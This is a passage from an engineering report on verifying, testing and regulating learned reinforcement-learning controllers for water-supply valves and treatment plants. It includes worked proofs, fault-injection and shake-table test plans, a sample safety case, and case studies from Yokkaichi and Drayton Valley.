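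CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI system, without giving that system permanent access back in. This works well for a model that advises staff. But a policy that controls a valve from a supplier's cloud service needs access back into the network to send commands. The policy can instead run on the field computer beside the valve, where staff can install updates after testing them. This requires more site visits, but the policy, like a local supervisor, keeps working if the link fails.

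Mechanical limits help against attackers as well as bad control policies. Someone who has taken over the controller can change a speed limit in its software, but not the gearing.

Water suppliers' legal duties on cybersecurity are uneven. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to electronic control systems, and to review the assessment every five years. In 2023 EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the states' regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations challenged it in court. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires larger drinking-water suppliers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

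### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water. These duties cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. It is not obvious whether a learned valve controller counts as a safety component.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of "safety component". The term now excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that lowers night-time pressure to reduce leakage therefore appears to be a safety component if its failure could empty the hydrants or let contamination into the pipes, even though its purpose is efficiency.

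The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out in May, before the final amendment, and focus more on whether the AI itself performs a protective function. They class AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic without directly changing anything. By analogy, a policy that commands a valve in a town's water supply might be high-risk, while one that only makes recommendations in shadow mode might not be.

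The draft is less clear about maintenance. One passage counts AI that detects worn parts as a safety component if neglecting those parts could directly lead to physical harm. A later example excludes predictive maintenance for roads because other safeguards exist. A utility that used AI to predict which shutoff valves were about to stick could find support in the draft for either counting it as a safety component or excluding it.

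The European Commission would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This is welcome because it gives suppliers a reason to include independent protection, but the test should be whether the backup would survive the same event that makes the main system fail. A second controller that reads the same blocked level sensor could meet the Commission's wording while giving the town little protection.

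The draft also limits this category to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as a narrow gateway. A small utility that has not been identified as critical would not have the high-risk duties if it installed the same controller on the same kind of valve, although an earthquake would be just as dangerous for its customers.

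European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this category's duties. That is 16 months later than planned, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems that follow the official European standards are legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. Until the others appear, the supplier of a high-risk valve controller has to work out for itself how to show that the controller is accurate and robust enough.

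## Proofs and tests before installation

Before a learned controller is connected to a water main, its supplier can try to prove that it behaves acceptably, and can test it. A proof covers every input in a chosen range, including those no tester would think of, but it applies to a mathematical model. Tests can include the real valve, but only in conditions the testers set up.

### Bounding the command

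Take a very small neural network for a motor-driven valve. Its input e is the pressure error in metres (setpoint minus measurement), and its output u is the number of percentage points by which the valve opens further at each step:

u = ReLU(2e) − 3 × ReLU(e − 1)

ReLU, a function found in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sensor is slightly uncertain, e may lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest proof method, finds the range of each term separately and then combines them:

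| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2e) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 × ReLU(e − 1) | 0 | 0.3 |
| u | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | 2.2 − 0 = 2.2 |

These bounds are correct but too wide. The true range is 1.8 to 2.0, because u equals 2e for errors up to 1 metre and 3 − e for larger errors. The lower bound of 1.5 combines the first term at e = 0.9 with the second at e = 1.1, although e can't have both values at once. If the utility allows at most 2.1 points per step, interval arithmetic can't prove that this network complies, even though it does.

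Straight-line bounds keep track of e and do better. ReLU(e − 1) is never less than two-thirds of (e − 1), so:

u ≤ 2e − 3 × ⅔ × (e − 1) = 2

Between e = 0.9 and e = 1.1, ReLU(e − 1) is also at most 0.5 × (e − 0.9), the line joining its values at the two ends. So u ≥ 0.5e + 1.35, which is at least 1.8. Together, the two lines give the exact range of u.

The fraction two-thirds was chosen so that e cancels out. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that optimises such lines automatically. The software first searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it computes bounds. If those are too wide, it splits the input range and tries each part again, running tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the controller is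 unsafe.

Researchers now try verification software on very large neural networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest whose benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN. A false proof is worse than no proof, so it is sensible that a wrong answer loses 150 points while a correct one earns 10.

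Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs the controller rounds its results, so even with a correct proof, an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used for judging and tolerated output differences of up to 0.0001, but acknowledge that borderline cases remain. A utility can avoid the problem by proving a stricter limit than it needs, such as 2.05 points instead of 2.1.

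A program outside the network can cap the size of each command without any proof, so it's more useful to prove that the command has the right sign. For example, the valve should never close while the pressure is too low. The small network fails this check. When the error e is above 1 metre, its output is 3 − e, which is negative above 3 metres. If the sensor's connection snaps and the reading falls to zero with a setpoint of 40 metres, the network commands the valve to close by 37 points. Tests with errors near 1 metre would not reveal this, so the proof should cover every reading the network can receive, including those caused by a broken sensor or connection.

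### Following the plant for several steps

Whether a command is safe also depends on what the plant does next. Suppose that each point of opening raises the pressure by 0.1 metres:

next error = e − 0.1 × u

If the error e is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and the controller's output u is between 1.8 and 2.0, the next error is between 0.70 and 0.92 metres. Software can feed this range back into the network and repeat the calculation. Each step produces a reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for every step calculated.

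The true range after one step is 0.72 to 0.91, slightly narrower than the calculated one, and the excess width carries over into the next calculation. If each step overestimated the width by 10%, the calculated range would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps. It might then include an empty main, a state the real plant could never reach.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four programs on 12 control problems of this kind. None involves water, but the results give an idea of what is feasible:

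| Problem | Plant states | Network | Simulated time | Time to a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 0.1 to 3 s |
| Drive a simple vehicle to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | 7 to 11 s |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 135 s, 412 s or no proof |
| The same, training for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 2 to 33 s |
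| Bring a drone to its target altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | 33 s, 3,466 s or no proof |
| Limit a docking spacecraft's speed | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No proof |

A plant state is a number the model tracks, such as a position or speed. The spacecraft has only four plant states, but no program could prove that it meets the full requirement, mainly because its speed limit is a curved function of distance. One program that failed on the drone found a proof after the researchers made the range of starting states 100 times narrower in each direction, a restriction that readers could easily miss if they saw only the word "verified".

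The robot results suggest that a utility should decide before training begins whether it wants a proof. One program took 412 seconds to check the ordinary controller and 2 seconds to check the one trained to tolerate uncertain readings.

Some programs are getting faster fairly quickly. One took 40 minutes on a double pendulum in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a program that alternates between bounding and splitting, on the plant as well as the network. It proved the braking-car problem in 0.5 seconds, while the two older programs most similar in method took 12 and 111 seconds. Neither it nor any of its competitors could prove the tested version of the drone problem, which treats time as a series of steps.

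These periods are short for a water supply. Fifty control steps are enough for the drone, but at one reading every 10 seconds they cover just over eight minutes of pressure control.

### Stability

A stability proof covers all future time. Engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the setpoint and positive elsewhere, and it must shrink at every step.

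For the small network, the square of the error works over part of the range. Up to 1 metre, the next error is 0.8e, so its square shrinks by 36% at each step. Between 1 and 3 metres, the next error is 1.1e − 0.3, which is smaller than e. At exactly 3 metres the network leaves the valve where it is, and above that it closes the valve and the error grows. The loop therefore recovers from any error between 0 and 3 metres. It doesn't recover from excess pressure, because the network has no unit that responds to a negative error.

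The method can also allow for disturbances of limited size. If rising demand lowers the pressure by up to 0.1 metres per step, an error of up to 0.5 metres will not grow beyond 0.5 metres, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. An earthquake can cause disturbances larger than the assumed limit. If a half-bar pressure swing made one reading 5 metres too low, the network would close the valve by at least 2 points.

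Finding and checking a Lyapunov function becomes much harder as the plant's number of states grows. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports proofs that took 3 to 4 seconds for plants with two states, but 21 hours for a pole on a cart, which has four. For a drone with six states, it took 58 hours to prove only that the drone stays within a certain region. The researchers had no proof for a drone with 12 states. They simulated more than a million flights, all of which settled, but a search could often find states where the Lyapunov function did not decrease.

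Training can make the proof easier here too. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) penalise the controller during training wherever the verifier's bounds are too weak. They proved stability for a six-state drone in 49 seconds, and for a harder version with eight dimensions in 0.8 hours. These times can't be fairly compared with the 58 hours, because their model moves in discrete steps and the other moves continuously. Shi and colleagues also caution that they considered only plants with few dimensions.

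### A proof covers the model

A pendulum problem from the competition shows that whether a controller passes can depend on how time is modeled. The pendulum must swing into a safe range within half a second and stay there for another half second. Three programs proved that it does when the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth program modeled the command as changing continuously, and the same controller failed because the pendulum reached the safe range too late. Akinwande and colleagues kept the 0.05-second updates but also advanced the pendulum in steps of that length, and the same network failed again.

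Many details of a valve loop add states to its model. With a step every 10 seconds, a 30-second delay adds three states, one for each command that has not yet taken effect. To include water hammer, an engineer might divide a 1,200-metre main into 20 segments, each with its own flow and pressure, which adds another 40. A model of this size may be feasible, since *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports tests on robotic systems with up to 72 dimensions. But stiction, grit and loose linkages are harder to model accurately than the flight of a drone.

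A proof that uses a learned model of the plant still applies only to the model. For example, one stability benchmark in the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them. An engineer can treat the difference between model and plant as a disturbance and prove that the loop tolerates it, but somebody has to measure that difference on real equipment, including worn equipment.

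### Breaking the simulation on purpose

Tests can begin with the same simulation used for training, preferably alongside one that a different team built. In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce failures and record how the loop responds. A plan for a valve might include these:

| Fault | Range to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading freezes | 10 seconds to 1 hour | Valve keeps moving after the reading has expired |
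| Readings arrive late | 1 to 30 seconds | Pressure swings grow |
| Friction increases | Jumps of 0.5 to 5 points | Valve travel exceeds a daily limit |
| Reading drops to zero | At any opening | Valve runs fully open or shut |
| Linkage slips | 1 to 10 points | Pressure error persists |

The utility should set the limits before seeing the test results. It should also run the existing PID controller through the same faults, because no controller could handle some of them.

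Testing single faults is not enough, because an earthquake can freeze a reading, delay radio signals and jam the valve within seconds. Ten kinds of fault make 45 pairs, and with five severities per fault, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125 cases. Starting each case once at each hour of the day gives 27,000 runs. At 10 seconds per run, one computer needs 75 hours, so a small utility's contractor could do this over a long weekend.

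Timing can matter as much as the choice of faults. A reading that freezes while the tank is full at midnight may do no harm, but the same fault just before the morning peak could empty the tank. Random tests can easily miss the worst time for a fault. A search program can instead shift each fault in time and keep the changes that bring the water level closest to its minimum.

### Adding the real computer and the real valve

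A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real equipment to a simulated plant. The first version uses the field computer that will be installed in the valve chamber. The simulator sends it sensor currents of 4 to 20 milliamps, and the computer returns valve commands as it would if connected to a real main.

Testing the control computer with real electrical signals can reveal mistakes that a software simulation leaves out. For example, a sensor covering 0 to 10 bar sends 10.4 milliamps at 4 bar. If someone has configured the computer for a sensor that covers 0 to 16 bar, it reads that signal as 6.4 bar and starts closing the valve. The tests should also include a restart, because a policy that uses its last ten readings has none after a power cut.

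Engineers need to test the supervisor against worse behavior than the policy is likely to produce. They can load a fake policy that always commands the valve shut and check that the tank level never falls below its minimum. They can then try policies that always command the valve open, switch between open and shut at every step, or stop responding. The results hold for any future version of the policy, as long as the plant, the supervisor and the rest of the equipment stay the same.

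Next, the engineers add the real valve with its actuator and positioner. The simulator measures the valve's actual position, calculates the resulting flow and pressure, and sends the pressure back to the computer. The test now includes real friction, and also wear if the valve has spent ten years in a chamber. To reproduce surges, the simulator must track pressure waves. If the main is divided into 60-metre segments, a wave crosses each one in 0.05 seconds, so the simulator must update at least 20 times a second.

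### Standard shake tests

IEC 60068-3-3 is the usual guide to seismic tests outside the nuclear industry. It covers tests of full-size equipment on a vibration table, which are meant to show that the equipment works during an earthquake, after it, or both (IEC, 2019). If the buyer has data on earthquakes at the site, the test can reproduce them. Otherwise, the guide provides a standard response spectrum, a curve showing how strongly simple structures with different natural frequencies would respond to the shaking.

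The shake table can replay a complex earthquake-like motion or vibrate at one frequency at a time. IEC's list of single-frequency tests includes a sweep through a range of frequencies, short bursts called sine beats, and continuous vibration. The table may move along one, two or three axes. iTeh Standards' *Environmental testing*, a summary of the guide, also mentions monitoring the equipment's function during the test.

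Nuclear plants use a stricter procedure, long known as IEEE 344 and now a joint standard, IEC/IEEE 60980-344. The test must account for ageing that could make the equipment more vulnerable. It then allows for several smaller earthquakes, followed by at least one of the size at which the plant must still be able to shut down safely. This order is worth copying for water valves, because a corroded bracket that survives the first shock may break in a later one.

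Neither procedure guarantees good control. The nuclear standard sets no level of shaking and no performance requirement (IEC, 2020), so the buyer has to specify both. If the buyer requires only that a pressure sensor work after the shaking, the sensor can pass even if its readings were wildly wrong during it. Even a limit on errors during the shaking, such as the 10% that Westinghouse allowed, can be too loose for control. The valve is tested separately and can pass by following its commands perfectly, even if the controller would send it bad ones.

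### Shaking the loop while it runs

A better test for a learned controller keeps the loop closed on the shaking table. Engineers bolt the sensor, positioner, valve and field computer to one frame, so that everything shakes together as it would in the chamber. A small pump and regulator apply the simulated pressure to the real sensor. An accelerometer on the frame measures how hard the pipe is moving, and the simulator uses this reading to add the pressure from the accelerating water. The positioner has to hold the commanded opening while its linkage shakes.

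The engineers start with vibration of about 0.02 g, like that from a passing truck, then increase it to 0.05 g for a roller and 0.26 g for an earthquake like the one at North Anna. At each level they run the loop three times, once with the learned controller, once with PID and once with a fixed command. If the valve moves even with a fixed command, the fault lies in the positioner or the valve. A utility might require, for example, that an hour of traffic vibration add no more than 10% to the valve's travel, and that the pressure return to within half a metre of the setpoint five minutes after the earthquake.

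A standard frequency sweep can miss the slow false swings that appear when vibration is close to the sampling rate. For a controller that takes 10 readings a second, vibration within 0.05 Hz of 10 Hz produces false swings that last 20 seconds or more. A sweep at one octave per minute, a common rate, passes through that band in less than a second:

60 × log₂(10.05 / 9.95) = 0.87 seconds

The valve would barely start to respond, so engineers should hold the table at 9.95 Hz for several minutes, and do the same near 20 and 30 Hz.

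IEC 60068-3-3 excludes fragility tests, in which engineers increase the shaking until something fails. A utility with a spare valve should consider running one anyway, because a pass at 0.26 g doesn't show whether the equipment would fail at 0.3 g or at 1 g. The test would also show the order in which parts fail, which matters because it is much better for the learned policy's sensor to fail before the supervisor's.

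A shake-table result also depends on which unit is tested. According to BSI's *Environmental testing supporting documentation and guidance seismic test methods for equipment*, choosing a representative unit and extending its result to similar units takes analysis that is outside the guide's scope. Similarity is fairly easy to judge for metal parts but harder for learned policies, because two versions with the same number of neurons can respond differently to the same vibration-distorted reading. Engineers don't need to repeat the shake-table test after every retraining, however. They can record how the shaking distorted the sensor and positioner, add those distortions to the simulation, and run the new policy there before deciding whether it needs another physical test.

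### How long a test must run

The 3/N rule used earlier for earthquake detectors has a counterpart for hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

After T failure-free hours, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. To show fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours, the best rate that an ordinary controller may claim under IEC 61511, they need:

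3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours, or 34 years

If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that staff notice every failure and that the test conditions match later operation. Valve wear violates the assumption of a constant rate. So does retraining the policy, because the earlier test hours were run with a different controller. The test may also include no damaging earthquake. At a site that has one every 50 years on average, a 34-year test has an even chance of including none.

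A hundred valves can accumulate 300,000 operating hours in 125 days. If they serve different kinds of district, the policy is tested under more varied demand. But four months of testing on new valves provides no evidence about a ten-year-old valve, and running a hundred copies of the policy on similar streets in mild weather adds little to what a single copy would have shown.

Testing rare conditions directly is more efficient. A shaking table can replay 60 earthquake records, which is as many damaging earthquakes as the site in the earlier example would have in 3,000 years. If the loop handles them all, engineers can expect less than one earthquake failure there in 1,000 years. The records must resemble earthquakes at the site, and they must differ from one another, because a policy that handles a record well once will probably do so again.

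Rare-event simulation uses a similar idea. Imagine that a tank has a one-in-a-million chance per day of falling below its minimum level. A direct simulation needs about 33 million days to estimate this chance to within roughly 17%. Engineers can divide the fall into three stages instead:

| Stage | Chance |
|---|---|
| Level falls to 2 m | 1% |
| From there, it falls to 1.5 m | 1% |
| From there, it falls to the 1 m minimum | 1% |

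They run 10,000 simulations of the first stage and save the states of the hundred or so that reach 2 metres. They start the next 10,000 from those states, then do the same at 1.5 metres. Multiplying the probabilities from the three stages gives an estimate of one in a million, with about the same precision, from 30,000 runs.

Rare-event simulation reduces the computation needed, but every error in the simulator carries over into the estimate. If the simulator treats a burst main and a frozen sensor as independent, although one earthquake can cause both, the estimate could be a thousand times too low, and adding runs would not correct it. The method is more reliable for comparing two designs, such as takeover levels of 2.1 and 2.3 metres, because some of the simulator's errors affect both equally.

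### A safety case for one inlet valve

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. This one covers the inlet valve of the 40-square-metre tank from the earlier examples, where a policy decides when to fill the tank. The last column gives the condition under which the evidence stops applying, which is as important as the evidence itself.

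| Hazard | Protection | Evidence before installation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy keeps the valve shut and the tank runs low | Supervisor takes over at 2.1 m | Hardware-in-the-loop runs with a fake policy that always commands "shut" | Net outflow stays below 0.1 m³/s |
| Policy closes the valve because of an impossible reading | Check on each new version of the policy | Proof of the command's sign over the sensor's whole range | Field computer runs exactly the version in the proof |
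| Level reading freezes | Comparison with flow meters | Fault injection at every hour of the day, then on the real computer | Flow meters still work |
| Shaking makes the valve move needlessly | Electrical filter and speed limit | Closed-loop shake test, including steady vibration near the sampling rate | Chamber shakes no harder than the table did |
| Valve closes too fast and causes water hammer | Gearing that takes 5 minutes for full travel | Timed closure on the real main, with a fast pressure recorder | Nobody changes the gearing |
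| Earthquake stops the computer or jams the valve | Float switch and second inlet valve with its own battery | Shake test with the main power off, then yearly tests on site | Main that supplies the tank survives |

In the safety case, the policy's claimed failure rate is no better than IEC 61511 allows, so the float switch and second valve must meet the target calculated earlier of at most about one failure in 17 demands. About 50 successful operations in a row would demonstrate this with 95% confidence, and a crew could complete them in a few days. Tests on a new valve can't show how it will work after five years of rust, so the yearly tests must continue.

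The outflow condition is the weakest part of the case, because flow from a burst main could exceed the limit and the second inlet might not keep up either. The utility must ask the fire service, then add the separate rule for closing the outlet or record that it accepts this risk.

If the utility retrains the policy, it has to repeat the proof, the fault injection and at least the simulated version of the shake test. The evidence for the gearing, the float switch and the supervisor's takeover remains valid. Replacing the pressure sensor with a different model requires a new shake test, but the proof still holds if the range of readings is the same.

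## Learned controllers in working plants

The longest public record of a learned controller moving valves in a working plant appears to come from a chemical works in Japan, where one has run for more than four years. The best-described case in drinking water is the treatment plant at Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people. In both cases, most of the figures come from the company that supplied the controller or from its customer.

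### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, part of JSR Corporation until April 2022, makes synthetic rubber. At its Yokkaichi plant, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Staff have to hold the liquid in the column at a steady level, keep the product pure, and use as much waste heat as possible so the column needs less steam. Neither PID controllers nor the plant's more advanced control software could do all of this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that the company looked for a task that its existing controllers couldn't handle and left alone the loops that PID already handled well.

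The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, built a simulator of the column and trained a policy on it. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that Yokogawa's algorithm needs about 30 learning trials for this kind of work. By comparison, training a controller for Siraskar's simulated water valve took 8,430 episodes.

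According to a joint release with JSR (Yokogawa, 2022), engineers next ran the policy on past operating data, partly to see what it would have done when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If a command was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the engineers went back to training the policy.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's central control system. If the policy made recommendations as often as operators had adjusted the valves, it made 96 a day, or about 17,500 in all. A person can properly judge 96 recommendations a day, unlike the 30,000 from the hotel cooling policy, so human review was practical here. The published accounts don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected, which would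 be the most useful figure from this stage.

On 17 January 2022 the policy began setting the two valves directly. It ran for 35 days, during which no operator took over manually and all products met their specifications. Rule-based limits restricted its commands. The plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active, and staff had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. Operators could also stop the policy and return to conventional control.

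Several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they could do so, because the policy was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of, according to plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The column evidently gave them time to call, but the 40-square-metre tank in the earlier examples loses 0.15 metres of water a minute, so its operators should have permission in advance.

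Under conventional control, operators adjust these two valves every 15 minutes. After four years, some operators may never have done this for a full shift. The fallback therefore depends on practice, as does manual operation of a water network.

### How strong the ENEOS evidence is

Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year the policy coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. The release doesn't say which months the two companies compared, or whether they allowed for changes in the raw material.

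Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked these figures, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The controller's continued use is stronger evidence, because a manufacturer would be unlikely to keep it in routine production for four years if it regularly spoiled the product.

The record is less informative about rare failures. By the 3/T rule, 840 hours without a failure show only that failures happen less often than about once every 12 days. Four years without a failure would lower that limit to once every 16 months, if the policy stayed the same throughout.

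The 35-day trial and the year that followed probably didn't test the same policy. According to the 2023 release, the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements could be true if the old version still worked and the team replaced it anyway. By the time of that later account, the staff were preparing another version, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They planned to go back to the existing version if the new one failed.

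### Chemicals and backwashing at Drayton Valley

Drayton Valley takes its water from a river. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, and then draws the water through membrane filters. Several times a day, it pushes clean water backwards through the filters to wash them. Alberta Innovates, which helped fund the early pilot project, notes that a wrong dose of coagulant can clog the filters, which are expensive to clean and replace.

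RL Core Technologies, an Edmonton start-up, supplied the learned controllers. One changes the setpoint for the coagulant dose, and another changes the flow and duration of the reverse pulses that clean the membranes. The controllers choose these settings, and conventional equipment carries them out. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that operators set the range for the changes and that the software runs on servers at the plant. The system checks water quality every five minutes and acts every hour, whereas operators had mostly made changes once a day.

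Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in backwashing. It does not give a baseline or identify who took the measurements. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes the 13% as a cut in chemical costs compared with operators' dosing in 2025.

Alberta Municipalities also published a very different figure. Its *Municipal Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption Toolkit* (2025) credits the project with savings of 75% on chemicals, 11% on energy and 15% on backwash water. A local news site, Big West Country, repeated the 75%. The toolkit doesn't explain the higher figure, which may cover only one chemical or be a comparison with the town's old plant. The 13% is more believable because the supplier uses it and has no reason to understate its success.

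The evidence on backwashing is weaker. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that the membranes under its control became 25% more permeable in ten months, compared with a second set of filters. But another company's automated agent ran the second set until September, so for most of the period the comparison was not with ordinary operation. The page gives no figure for the water saved. RL Core's list of headline results includes a 14.6% reduction in backwashing, but the same sentence also mentions a different utility, EPCOR.

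RL Core normally assesses its own work. *The RL Tune Architecture* sets out a standard evaluation, with up to two weeks of baseline operation followed by AI control until week 26. That baseline is too short for a plant that treats river water. Suppose the water needs 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre during the spring thaw and 20 in late summer. A trial that took its baseline in the thaw and its results in late summer would show a one-third saving in coagulant, even if the policy had improved nothing.

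A fairer method is to alternate, with the policy in control one week and the operators the next. In 26 weeks this gives 13 pairs. If the difference within a pair typically varies by 10 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the average of all 13 is uncertain by:

10 / √13 = 2.8 points

A real saving of 13% would be easy to see. The staff would have to ignore the first day or so after each switch, because the effects of the previous dose last for hours.

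### Why the data drift

Before a policy controlled the main plant, researchers at the University of Alberta studied whether they could predict its sensor readings. *GVFs in the real world* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a plant with 480 sensor channels, each recorded once a second. In winter, clean water flows under the river ice. In spring, melting snow brings mud and organic matter, and summer rain can bring more. A reading can also jump because someone has cleaned the sensor or fitted a new membrane. Some causes of change, such as riverbed erosion, have no sensor.

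In one study, researchers trained a neural network on data from most of November and tested it on the first week of December. One copy stayed fixed while another kept updating from each new reading. Both started far from the correct values, and only the updating copy reached them. A network trained only on past data did well in an easier test, with four days of training and one day of prediction.

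This is good evidence that a model of the plant can go out of date within weeks, but only indirect evidence about control, because the network predicted temperature and pressure in recorded data and never changed a dose.

How fast a model should update depends on how fast the plant changes. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested predictors for the same plant one week, one month and three months after their data ended. The slowest-updating predictors did well at first but got worse as the gap grew. To see why, suppose the correct dose rises by 0.1 milligrams per litre each day, and each day's measurement has a typical error of 2 milligrams per litre. Each day the controller moves its estimate toward the new measurement by a fraction α, the learning rate. During a long, steady rise, the estimate trails the correct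 dose by 0.1/α, and the measurement errors add a typical error of 2 × √(α / (2 − α)).

| Learning rate α | Lag behind the correct dose | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 mg/L | 0.2 mg/L |
| 0.1 | 1 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L |
| 0.5 | 0.2 mg/L | 1.2 mg/L |

The middle rate is the best of the three here. If the dose stopped rising, the slowest would be best.

### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

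A control policy that is no longer updated can become badly wrong even when the equipment works properly. Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes an early experiment on a small pilot plant at Drayton Valley in which the policy learned to cut the chemical dose to zero, which was the best choice in winter. A town that stopped updating this policy in February would be sending muddy water to its filters without chemical treatment in April.

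If a policy keeps learning, it is no longer the one that engineers tested and approved. ENEOS Materials appears to use fixed versions and replace them occasionally. RL Core instead lets its policy keep learning. RLCore (2026), as the company now spells its name, advertises a product that adapts to seasons and worn equipment without manual retuning. Its managers told WaterWorld, in *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* (2026), that operators can always take over, partly because they have information the software lacks, such as an upcoming football game that will raise demand.

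One option is to approve a range of settings and let the policy learn within it. This works if every setting in the range is safe, in any order and for any length of time. A narrow range of coagulant doses might meet that condition, but a range of valve positions usually won't, because a tank can run dry even if the valve stays within the range.

Continued learning is a particular problem near ground vibration. In the earlier example, sensor noise of 0.05 bar reduced the best slope for a valve policy from 40 points per bar to 32. If three weeks of roadworks raised the noise to 0.2 bar, the same formula would give:

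40 × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 8 points per bar

A policy that learned during the roadworks could end up responding a quarter as strongly as before. It would still respond that weakly the day after the rollers left, so the valve would react too little if a main burst that day. An accelerometer beside the valve could pause the learning whenever the ground shakes, although the policy would still control the valve.

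For most water valves, it is safer to let a copy of the policy learn from live data without sending commands. Staff then test the copy and install it as a new version. The copy learns little about commands that the current policy never gives, so it may improve slowly. Valve friction changes over months or years, so a new version every few months should be enough, though a treatment plant might need one every week during the spring thaw.

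### Monitoring, versions and rollback

To decide when a policy needs replacing, staff need to monitor the equipment as well as the pressure or water quality. Suppose a valve normally travels the equivalent of 8 full strokes a day, and growing friction raises this to 10. An alarm set at 12 strokes would never sound, but a running total is more sensitive. Each day the software adds any travel above 9 strokes to the total or subtracts any shortfall, without letting the total fall below zero. It sounds an alarm when the total passes 5. At 10 strokes a day, the total rises by 1 daily, so the alarm sounds on the sixth day.

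If a policy keeps learning, the software can also run the approved version on the same readings and compare the two commands. It must always compare against the approved version, because a comparison with the previous day's version could miss gradual drift. A shift of 0.2 percentage points of valve opening a day adds up to 36 points in six months.

Version control means storing each policy along with everything needed to reproduce it, including its training data, reward, limits and sensor ranges. After an accident, investigators need to know which version issued the command. The copies need little storage. The prediction network at Drayton Valley had 722,945 weights, or about 2.9 megabytes at four bytes each, so hourly copies would take up about 25 gigabytes a year. A policy that updates every second would also need a log of its inputs, so that investigators could reconstruct the versions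 between copies.

Retesting is harder. Staff can replay old emergencies to a new version, as the engineers at Yokkaichi did, and see what it would have commanded, but the recording can't show how the plant would have responded to a different command. That requires a simulator. Coblin and colleagues built several from the plant's own data. Those based on neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 seconds of simulated time. One that stitched together recorded moments produced more realistic readings but reproduced the changes of a particular season poorly. A new version therefore still needs a period in which it only makes recommendations.

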